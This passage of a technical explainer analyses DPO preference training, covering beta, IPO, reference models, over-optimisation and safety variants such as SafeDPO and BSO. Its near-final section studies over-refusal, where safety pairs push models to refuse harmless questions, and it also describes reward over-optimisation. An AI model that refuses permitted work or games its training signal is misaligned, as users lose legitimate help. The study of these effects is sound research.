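Idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the perfectly trained policy would rank correctly. To calculate it, researchers need the reference model's probabilities, β and the proportion of raters who agreed with each preference. Most datasets lack that proportion because they record only one rater's choice or the majority's. A single recorded choice doesn't show that all raters would agree, and treating it as unanimous would make the ideal odds infinite.

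Chen and colleagues therefore used the Alpaca Farm validation set, in which four people compared each pair of responses. When all four people agreed, the researchers set the minority share to 0.001 to keep the odds finite. They didn't know the β behind every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the median result. The four tuned models they tested, Zephyr 7B DPO, Tülu 2 DPO 7B, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat, had actual ranking accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points below that median.

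This range is wide partly because it covers two ways of handling length. When Chen and colleagues compared average probabilities per token, the models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly, while the ideal accuracy was 73% for Gemma and 97–98% for the others. When they compared whole-response probabilities, the models ranked 40–42% correctly, and the ideal accuracy was 93–99%.

The second set of ideals is hard to reconcile with the formula. Idealised accuracy can only fall as β rises, so the median is the value for β = 1. At that setting, a unanimous vote, as coded, can correct a wrong ranking only if the reference log-ratio is below 6.9 nats, and a three-to-one vote only if it is below 1.1. An ideal of 99% would require almost all of the reference models' many wrong rankings to fall within these limits, which is unlikely for whole responses. The per-token gaps are probably safer to rely on, and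 three of the four are still above 40 points.

Most tuned models scored below 60% in the wider survey, which tested more than a dozen open models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. The exception was a synthetic set of instructions with paired answers, on which untuned models also did well. Llama 2 7B ranked 78% of those pairs correctly before chat training and 75% after. On UltraFeedback and a set of Stack Exchange answers, models had to rank more than two responses in the exact order, so those much lower scores aren't comparable with the rest.

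Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, often called HH-RLHF, allows a comparison of models before and after preference training. These are the results on its test pairs:

| Model family | Whole response: before, after | Per token: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before and after chat training | 46.3%, 46.2% | 52.1%, 52.0% |
| Tülu 2 7B, before and after DPO | 46.7%, 46.1% | 51.8%, 51.4% |
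| Zephyr 7B, before and after DPO | 46.2%, 46.5% | 49.5%, 50.9% |

With 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. GPT-2, a small 2019 model with no chat training, scored 46.0% on whole responses, level with Llama 2 Chat, so the measure captures little of what makes a chat model useful. The paper's description of the data mentions only the "helpful set", so these figures probably include few refusals of harmful requests.

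### Why training flips so few pairs

The released models could have fallen short of the ideal because they trained on other data, so Chen and colleagues ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF, with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B and three random seeds for each. They sorted a sample of training pairs by whether the reference model and the trained policy each ranked them correctly. The figure given earlier for Pythia, under 10% corrected, comes from this experiment. The policy also misranked some pairs that the reference model had ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, when the model was overfitting its training pairs.

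In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the DPO objective is at fault because its gradient weight can fade before the policy favors the chosen response. They call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1 and the chosen response trails the rejected one by 3 nats under the reference model. When training has reduced the deficit to 1 nat, the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still favors the rejected response.

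The proposed remedy, HyPO, changes one term of the loss. If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, HyPO leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Otherwise, it sets c to zero, so the weight depends only on how far the policy itself is from the right order. For the worked pair, the weight after training would be 0.55 instead of 0.31.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two losses on Llama-3-8B with the same SFT checkpoint, data and settings. Final ranking accuracy on evaluation pairs was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. When the judge compared the two models' answers directly, it preferred HyPO's 55.9% of the time. These results confirm on a newer model and another dataset, UltraFeedback, that DPO leaves many pairs in the wrong order, and they support the idea that the reference term is partly responsible. But removing that term from the misranked pairs raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points,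 and about 40% of all pairs were still in the wrong order.

Much of the remainder may be due to the data. Chen and colleagues noticed that hard pairs were much longer than easy ones, and that the chosen response was more clearly better in the easy pairs. A policy can't learn a general rule from pairs where the choice was nearly arbitrary, so it could correct them only by memorising them. This would explain why the corrections came after overfitting began.

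The loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the reference model. Suppose a labeller carelessly preferred a refusal to a good answer about how to kill a computer process. The reference model would probably give the good answer the higher probability, so c would be positive, and DPO's fading weight would limit the damage. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise in cases like this. A frozen reference model therefore slows the learning of bad labels as well as the correction of bad habits.

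A stronger reference model misranks fewer pairs, but it doesn't eliminate the errors. A model trained with SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and directly trains the policy's own ranking, still misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

### Does the order matter for what a model writes?

A policy samples responses from its whole distribution, and the order of two particular responses is a small part of that distribution. For example, a model might answer a harmful request with one standard set of instructions 20% of the time, refuse 20% of the time using a hundred wordings with a probability of 0.2% each, and give vague answers otherwise. If training on a single pair raises every wording of the refusal to 0.7% and lowers the instructions to 5%, the model now refuses 70% of the time. But the instructions are still about seven times as likely as the particular refusal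 in the training pair, so ranking accuracy does not improve. This example assumes that the gain spreads evenly to every refusal, which may not happen in real training.

Response length can produce the opposite error. Chosen responses in general preference data tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability and pushes ranking accuracy below 50%. Refusals, however, are often short. In a model that complies 99% of the time, a one-sentence refusal might have a log-probability of −12, while any particular 200-token answer has one near −71. The model then ranks the refusal correctly, by 59 nats, even though it almost never refuses. The flip threshold doesn't matter for such pairs because they are already in the correct order, but that order isn't evidence that the model is safe.

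Dividing by length does not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues report both versions, but they point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the normalised order may not match anything a user would see.

A low DPO loss limits how far the policy's accuracy can fall below the best possible, though it doesn't guarantee a correct order. Wills and colleagues study contextual preference accuracy, which is in effect reward accuracy over all possible comparisons, with ties counted as half. They show that the shortfall is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. This bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. They also caution that high accuracy doesn't establish that the policy gives better responses, because both responses in a pair may have become less likely.

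DPO often improves a model's answers even when the model still ranks many rejected responses above the chosen ones. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, from 14.2% to 24.6%. Their variant, which adds a term intended to rank every chosen response above the rejected one, reached 25.2%. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 19.2% before DPO, 28.9% with DPO and 32.6% with the variant. Ordinary DPO achieved most of the improvement on both tests. These tests measure general helpfulness, so the effect on refusal might be different.

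Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers to training prompts against the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, while the policy's weights were still close to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers speculate that a policy far from its starting point loses some of the writing ability it acquired in pretraining.

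A second experiment varied the reference model's influence by multiplying c by a factor between 0 and 2, with a separate model trained for each of nine values. At 1.25 and above, where the reference model had more influence than in ordinary DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With less influence, the policy moved further from the reference model, and ranking accuracy and win rate no longer changed together. Removing the reference term would make pairs easier to flip, but these results suggest that the extra flips would not reliably give better answers.

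*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO, still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure. It cites Chen and colleagues for the view that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence, but Chen and colleagues plotted the distance between the models' weights.

The loss is also a poor guide to when to stop training. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs examples in which the policy with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate. In the Pythia run, the win rate began to fall while the loss on held-out pairs was still improving, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have trained past the one with the highest win rate.

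## What beta controls

β has two roles in DPO. In the theory, it is the price of moving away from the reference model, charged per nat of KL divergence. In a training run, it is a number that multiplies each pair's gain in log-odds before that gain enters the loss. The two roles agree when many raters label each pair and some of them disagree. Most preference datasets record a single choice per pair, and then β restrains the policy much less than the theory suggests.

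### The same pair at different values of β

The ideal policy multiplies the reference odds by the rater odds raised to the power 1/β. In nats, it shifts the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If 90% prefer the refusal to the virus instructions, the rater odds are 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The ideal shift is therefore 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5.

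The refusal in the worked pair starts 10 nats behind the instructions. At β = 0.1, it ends 12 nats ahead, about 160,000 times as likely as the instructions. At β = 0.5, it is still 5.6 nats behind, and the instructions are about 270 times as likely as the refusal. The raters and the reference model are the same in both cases. With 90% rater agreement, the refusal becomes more likely than the instructions only if β is below 0.22.

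During training, β sets how quickly the gradient fades. The policy in the worked pair had gained 8 nats. If we keep that policy and change only β, the loss and the gradient weight change a great deal:

| β | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight | Ideal gain with 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.654 | 0.48 | 220 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 | 22 nats |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 4.4 nats |

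For the same policy, the loss is still near its starting value of 0.693 at β = 0.01 but close to zero at β = 0.5. Losses from runs with different values of β are therefore not comparable.

β also multiplies the whole gradient. With plain gradient descent, the first push on a pair is five times as strong at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1, but it fades sooner, and after a gain of about 5 nats the run with the smaller β has the stronger push. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels a constant factor like this. With Adam, β mainly decides when the push on a pair fades relative to other pairs, and the learning rate decides how big each step is.

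### When each pair has one label

Suppose ten raters compare the refusal with the instructions, and nine choose the refusal. The dataset then contains nine records that push the margin u up, each with weight σ(−u), and one that pushes it down with weight σ(u). The tenth rater's record stops the margin from growing once 9σ(−u) = σ(u), which happens at u = 2.2. At β = 0.1, that is a gain of 22 nats, exactly the ideal shift.

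When a pair has only one label, no conflicting label limits the margin. The gradient weight never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing and the loss keeps falling, and no finite margin minimises it. Changing β changes how fast this happens but doesn't make it stop.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism in general form. If everyone prefers one response, the Bradley-Terry model can match the data only with an infinite difference in reward, so the ideal policy gives the other response a probability of zero at any β. The same problem arises when people disagree but the dataset doesn't record it. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's choice always looks unanimous.

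RLHF trains on the same labels, so it should in principle have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularise these models, which keeps the reward differences finite, so the KL penalty can still counteract them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

A real network has some protection that the two-response argument leaves out, because it shares parameters across prompts. A label favouring compliance on a similar request probably weakens the push toward refusal slightly. It is hard to say by how much, and on clearly harmful requests almost all the labels may favour refusal.

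The developer wants the probability of the virus instructions to be near zero. But training has no natural point at which it stops pushing that probability down, and the continued push may also change the probabilities of other responses. In practice, the learning rate and the stopping time have to limit that change. This may be part of why DPO worked well only after people tried very low learning rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard remedy but also propose a different loss.

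### IPO, a loss with a target

Their method is identity preference optimization (IPO). Its objective rewards the policy for the probability that a rater prefers its response to one drawn from the data, minus β times the KL divergence. This probability can't exceed one, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward has no upper limit. Write h for the gain in log-odds since the reference model:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2 \right]$$

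The IPO loss is zero when the gain equals 1/(2β) and rises on both sides of that target. (The IPO paper writes β as τ.) At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. The policy in the worked pair has gained 8 nats, so IPO would pull it back towards the reference model, while DPO would push it further away.

The target of 1/(2β) comes from a case with two equally common responses in the data, where all raters prefer the same one. If the preferred response is compared with a response drawn at random from the data, half the time it is compared with a copy of itself, which counts as a 0.5 chance of winning, and otherwise it always wins. Its average chance of winning is therefore 0.75, and the other response's is 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by β gives 1/(2β).

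For the same two-response case at β = 0.1, the two methods have these ideal gains:

| Raters who prefer the refusal | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1 nat |
| 75% | 11 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | no limit | 5 nats |

A dataset that records 90% agreement as unanimity raises IPO's target by only one nat. Under DPO, the same error removes the limit altogether.

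The drawback is that IPO can reach zero loss while leaving a pair in the wrong order. In the worked pair, the refusal starts 10 nats behind, and at β = 0.1 it gains at most 5. As Chen and colleagues point out, perfect ranking accuracy under IPO requires a target large enough to overcome the reference log-ratio of every pair. The worked pair needs β below 0.05, and a pair that starts 50 nats behind needs β below 0.01. But a β that low also gives pairs already in the right order a target of 50 nats.

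Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems without language models. In one, the data contained one comparison for each pair among three responses, and the labels put the three in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave nearly all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as β rose. They also report that DPO gave a probability of zero to a response that never won. (The dataset printed for that test contains no comparison with the response in question, so it is probably a misprint.)

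*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes much the same argument in safety training, describing an IPO version of its method on the grounds that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

IPO's target still applies only to the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that DPO and IPO both limit how far the ratio of the two probabilities moves from the reference ratio, but not how far each probability moves. If the refusal's log-probability falls by 8 nats and that of the instructions falls by 13, the model meets IPO's target of 5 exactly, even though the refusal has become less likely.

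A developer can also undo the restraint by repeating the procedure, because β limits the change in each round but not the total. Suppose each round of IPO reaches its 5-nat target on the worked pair, and the developer then makes the trained policy the new reference model. The refusal's deficit shrinks from 10 nats to 5, then to zero, and after a third round the refusal leads by 5 nats. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse such loops when the policy also supplies new responses for comparison. They prove that with aggressive updates the policy can oscillate if preferences run in a cycle, or collapse onto a few responses if preferences are strongly ordered. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings under which the process converges.

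### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In the sentiment experiment described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and measured each policy every 100 steps. Their curve of reward against divergence doesn't isolate the effect of β, because a policy early in a run with a low β can be as far from the reference model as one late in a run with a high β. The same classifier labelled the pairs and scored the finished policies, so a policy couldn't do well by the labels' standard and badly by the true one. Rafailov and colleagues did not meaningfully tune β for summarisation.

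Human preference labels are only a sample of what people want, and a policy can fit them too well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second one. Raising the second model's score too far can lower the gold score, which is called over-optimisation.

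Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can overoptimize even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each loss, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with a weak KL constraint performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

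They fitted this hump with a formula from the RLHF study,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where R is the win rate here and a and b are fitted constants. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, though a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and a fall, but they don't establish this exact curve.

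The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO generally ended closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results, which come from language models rather than toy problems, support the theoretical argument for a bounded target. Penalising long summaries did not remove the hump, so length bias can't fully explain it.

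Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a small example of how the DPO loss can allow a bad policy. Suppose the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring response A to B and the other preferring B to A, and the reference model gives all responses equal probability. Any policy that gives A and B the same probability then minimises the loss. That probability could be one half each, or it could be close to zero, with nearly all the rest on an unseen response C. The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish these policies, but the loss on the pairs doesn't.

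### Lowering β in chat models

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varied β on two models of about 7 billion parameters, the SFT versions of Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B) and Tülu 2. Both were trained on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs scored by GPT-4, and checkpoints were chosen by validation loss. The score below is from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Ranking accuracy is how often the policy itself ranks held-out pairs correctly.

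| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2: score | Tülu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Zephyr and Tülu 2 were originally trained with β = 0.1. Both models did better with a β five or ten times smaller, but the margin for error was small. Tülu 2 scored best at 0.02, but at 0.01 it scored worse than it had before DPO.

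Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, even after the answers became unusable. A lower β flips the ranking of more pairs, as the formula for the ideal policy predicts. The accuracy of the implicit reward stayed between 72% and 78% throughout, so a developer who monitored only that figure would have missed both the rise in ranking accuracy and the collapse in answer quality.

Liu, Liu and Cohan measured the average change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary to see what went wrong at low β. A small group of tokens changed enormously, and the group grew as β fell. Some tokens became about 22,000 times less likely on average. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the token that ends a response had the largest drop, and models trained with a low β generally wrote longer answers. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's average answer length was 359, up from 205 before DPO. A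 penalty on whole responses evidently doesn't prevent extreme changes to individual tokens. Refusal pairs might affect length differently, since the chosen response is often the shorter one.

Removing the reference model entirely made the Mistral model worse. A loss that used only the policy's own log-probabilities scored at most 12.84, with answers averaging 745 in length. Another version kept a reference but compared each response with its probability without the prompt, and it scored 13.63. DPO at its best β also beat ORPO, which has no reference model, by 16.25 to 14.7. ORPO had previously looked better than DPO because the comparison used Zephyr, with β at 0.1. Any claim that a new loss beats DPO therefore depends on whether somebody tuned β for DPO too.

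### A stronger reference model

The reference model need not be a copy of the starting policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan replaced it with one of two stronger chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on the same test, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. These are the best scores across values of β:

| Model being trained | Its own SFT copy as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
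|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it was related to the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tülu 2 is built on Llama 2. Llama 3 is far stronger than Mistral Instruct, but the Mistral model did slightly worse with Llama 3 as its reference than with its own SFT copy. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that similarity is what matters, though four combinations are too few to settle the question, and the gain for Tülu 2 was less than one point.

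With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the SFT copy. This makes sense, because a large β holds the policy near a better model than the one it started from. It may also limit how much the policy can improve, as the Mistral model came very close to its reference's score but didn't pass it.

The same change could matter for refusals. Suppose the policy initially gives the virus instructions a log-probability 10 nats higher than the refusal, but the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability. At β = 0.1, the first reward margin is −1 instead of zero, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient weight is 0.73. Any positive margin would now mean that the policy gives the refusal a higher probability than the instructions. These experiments measured only instruction following, so whether a more cautious reference model would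 improve refusals remains open.

### Choosing β for safety pairs

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues report similar over-optimisation with Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. None of the experiments described here varied β on harmlessness pairs and measured both harmful answers and over-refusal, so the best values for chat, 0.01 and 0.02, may not suit safety training. A lower β would allow larger shifts towards refusal on harmful prompts, but more of that shift could also spread to harmless prompts that resemble them. A useful test would also have to vary the learning rate and the stopping time, because with single labels these provide much of the limit on how far the model moves from the reference model.

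A single β also fits some pairs badly. With 90% agreement, a pair that starts 10 nats behind needs β below 0.22 to flip, and one that starts 50 nats behind needs it below 0.044. A developer could use an adaptive β, which changes from pair to pair or during training, although none of these experiments tested one. Some safety variants add a margin to the loss instead. A rule for adapting β is difficult to choose because lowering β wherever the reference model strongly favours the rejected response would correct more of the model's mistakes but, like HyPO, could also amplify wrong labels. The rule would need separate evidence about the label, such as agreement among several raters.

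## Applying DPO to harmlessness: pairs, labels and safety variants

DPO trains the model to favour whichever response the dataset marks as chosen. The loss has no term for harm, so the effect on safety depends on the question labellers answered when they compared the two responses.

### How developers make harmlessness pairs

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset used in several experiments described earlier, includes conversations that discuss abuse, violence and self-harm. Each pair has a single label showing which response was preferred. The label doesn't show whether the rejected response was dangerous or just worse, or whether both responses were dangerous.

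PKU-SafeRLHF, from the PKU-Alignment group, labels helpfulness and safety separately. Each prompt has two responses, and the labels record which is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe at all. Papers that use it generally credit BeaverTails, a 2023 human-preference dataset by Ji and colleagues that also separates the two judgements. Most of the experiments below use a subset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs.

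Developers can also build pairs from a refusal and a harmful answer, as in the virus example. Safety tags allow something similar with existing data. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) used the tags in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K to pair safe responses with unsafe ones. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead treated the response labeled safer as the preferred one. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) started from the helpfulness labels and used the tags to correct them. Two models trained on "PKU-SafeRLHF" may therefore have learned from quite different comparisons.

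### When the better answer is also unsafe

Suppose a user asks for a computer virus. One response contains complete, working code and the other a rough outline with several mistakes. Both are unsafe, but a labeller who has to say which is more helpful will pick the code. DPO will then train the model to favour the code over the outline, which pushes it towards writing better viruses.

A safety comparison would favour the outline, which is an improvement. But DPO would still raise the likelihood of one harmful answer relative to another, because neither is a refusal.

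If the pair does contain a refusal, a labeller judging helpfulness may well prefer the unsafe code because it answers the request. Nguyen and colleagues point out that helpfulness data has this problem in general, since the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one.

### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

One way to combine the two judgements is to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Write r for the helpfulness reward and c for a cost that is positive when a response is unsafe. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDPO*, state the goal as

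$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } c(x,y) \le 0$$

for every prompt and every response the policy can give. The best policy under this limit gives unsafe responses a probability of zero.

Most earlier methods limit only the average cost, which is a much weaker constraint. If a refusal has a cost of −1 and the virus instructions have a cost of 9, a policy that refuses 90% of the time and supplies the instructions 10% of the time has an average cost of zero, so it satisfies an average limit of zero.

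Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the average harm of the policy's responses. It trains a reward model and a cost model, which scores harm, then runs a version of PPO that subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ adapts during training, which increases the penalty for harm while the policy exceeds the limit. This requires the full RLHF pipeline plus one more model.

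SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the reinforcement learning with two rounds of direct training, one for helpfulness and then one for safety. The formula for the best policy shows why the work can be split in this way. For a fixed λ,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta} = \big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}\big)\, e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$$

The bracket on the right is, up to a constant, the best policy for helpfulness alone. If a second round of training on safety pairs uses that policy as its reference model, perfect training produces the same policy as training on both goals together. In practice, the second round may undo some of the first because training is imperfect. A variant of SACPO merges the policies from the two rounds. Kim and colleagues object that SACPO still relies on the weaker, average limit and on several stages of training.

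### SafeDPO: a swap and a margin

Kim and colleagues keep the strict limit by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, which makes its probability under the best policy zero. They leave the rewards of safe responses unchanged. The method assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model gives a reasonable probability to at least one safe response, which can be a refusal such as "I cannot answer that".

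With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a safe response always beats an unsafe one. No cost model is needed to produce such labels. It is enough to swap the two responses in any pair where the unsafe one won. A margin Δ then makes the loss more demanding on mixed pairs, which contain one safe and one unsafe response:

| More helpful response | Other response | Chosen in training | Margin |
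|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The more helpful one | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | The safe one | Δ |
| Unsafe | Safe | The safe one, after a swap | Δ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The more helpful one | 0 |

The bottom row covers the two virus answers. This version of SafeDPO still trains the model to prefer the working code, although both answers have a modified reward of minus infinity, which gives no basis for ranking one above the other. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe SafeDPO as discarding such pairs, and Nguyen and colleagues discard them in their own method. Discarding them seems better than training on them.

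Let u be the reward margin after any swap, and let h be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The SafeDPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

With Δ = 5, for example, a mixed pair starts with a loss of 5.01 instead of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.99 instead of 0.50. Its weight falls to one half only when u reaches 5, which at β = 0.1 means a gain of 50 nats for the safe response. After the same gain, a pair of two safe responses would have a weight below 0.01.

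Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the best policy. That policy already has an infinite margin on mixed pairs, and the margin stays infinite after subtracting a finite Δ such as 5. But training stops at a finite margin, where Δ greatly affects the size of the loss gradient.

They report that the swap alone performed about as well as earlier safety methods, that adding the margin improved safety further, and that the full method was competitive with the best alternatives on both preference and safety. The full method needs only helpfulness preferences and a safety tag for each response.

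### BSO: deriving the margin from a ratio

Nguyen and colleagues call the margin a heuristic, because it does not come from the objective that SafeDPO is meant to optimise. They start from a finite penalty C, so that the reward of an unsafe response is r − C. Let y_s be a safe response, y_u an unsafe one, and α the share of raters who find the safe one more helpful. The best policy then satisfies

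$$\frac{\pi^*(y_s \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_u \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{C/\beta}$$

This is the earlier formula for the ideal odds with one extra factor for safety. In the worked pair, the refusal starts 10 nats behind the instructions. If nine in ten raters find the instructions more helpful, the refusal falls another 22 nats behind at β = 0.1. The penalty adds C/β in the refusal's favor, so C must exceed 3.2 for the refusal to become more likely than the instructions. At C = 5, the refusal ends 18 nats ahead.

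These ratios, taken over all pairs of responses, determine the whole policy, so BSO trains by matching them. For each pair, it compares the odds in the raters' choices with the odds the policy implies once the penalty is included. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a type of distance built from a convex function. Different convex functions give different losses with the same best policy. The logistic one gives exactly the SafeDPO loss, with C in place of Δ, so the margin can be derived.

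The derivation applies to the original helpfulness labels, but the practical algorithm changes them. Without a swap, a label that favours the virus code keeps training the model towards that code. A large C makes this effect tiny but doesn't reverse it, and with one label per pair, there is no opposing label to offset it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore swap these pairs, as SafeDPO does, and then train with a moderate C. After the swap, no label favours the unsafe response, so the best margin on a mixed pair is infinite again, and C affects only how hard and how long training pushes towards it, much as Δ does.

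In practice, SafeDPO and BSO differ in their gradient weights. SafeDPO's weight can't exceed 1, while the weight in BSO's default version grows exponentially with C. BSO's best setting in one set of experiments was C = 30 with a growth parameter of 0.2. At that setting, the formula taken literally gives a mixed pair a starting weight about 10¹⁵ times that of a pair with two safe responses. Gradient clipping or something similar probably keeps the training stable.

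Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and scored the answers with a reward model and a cost model from the group that made the dataset. BSO combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than Safe RLHF, SACPO or SafeDPO on both models. On harmlessness alone, it scored only slightly better than SafeDPO on the Qwen model, and harmlessness dropped once C reached 40. These scores don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

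### Why safety pairs raise over-refusal

In data that pairs safe responses with unsafe ones, the preferred response is always the more cautious one. If the prompts are mostly harmful, the data contains no examples in which refusing is a mistake. The model can then fit the pairs either by learning to recognise harmful requests or by refusing anything that mentions viruses, weapons or killing.

The reference model does little to prevent the policy from refusing harmless prompts, because DPO compares the two models only on the responses in the dataset. A harmless prompt outside the dataset contributes nothing to the loss, however much the policy's refusal rate on it changes.

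Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless questions about computer viruses. Safety training raises the log-odds of refusal by 12 nats on harmful virus requests, and 40% of that gain carries over to the harmless questions, so the model now refuses 55% of them. If training had stopped at a gain of 6 nats, the model would refuse 10%. The carryover isn't a fixed fraction in real models, but the example shows why it matters that DPO keeps widening the margin on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

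The loss alone does not cause over-refusal. In the Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier, DPO on general chat preferences made models refuse less. To reduce over-refusal, a developer could add pairs in which the chosen response answers a harmless question about viruses and the rejected one refuses it. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that future work use data that better covers benign but difficult requests.

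### Suan: stopping sooner

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed their loss, Suan, around the size of each push rather than deriving it from RLHF. It has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log \sigma(m + \tau) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

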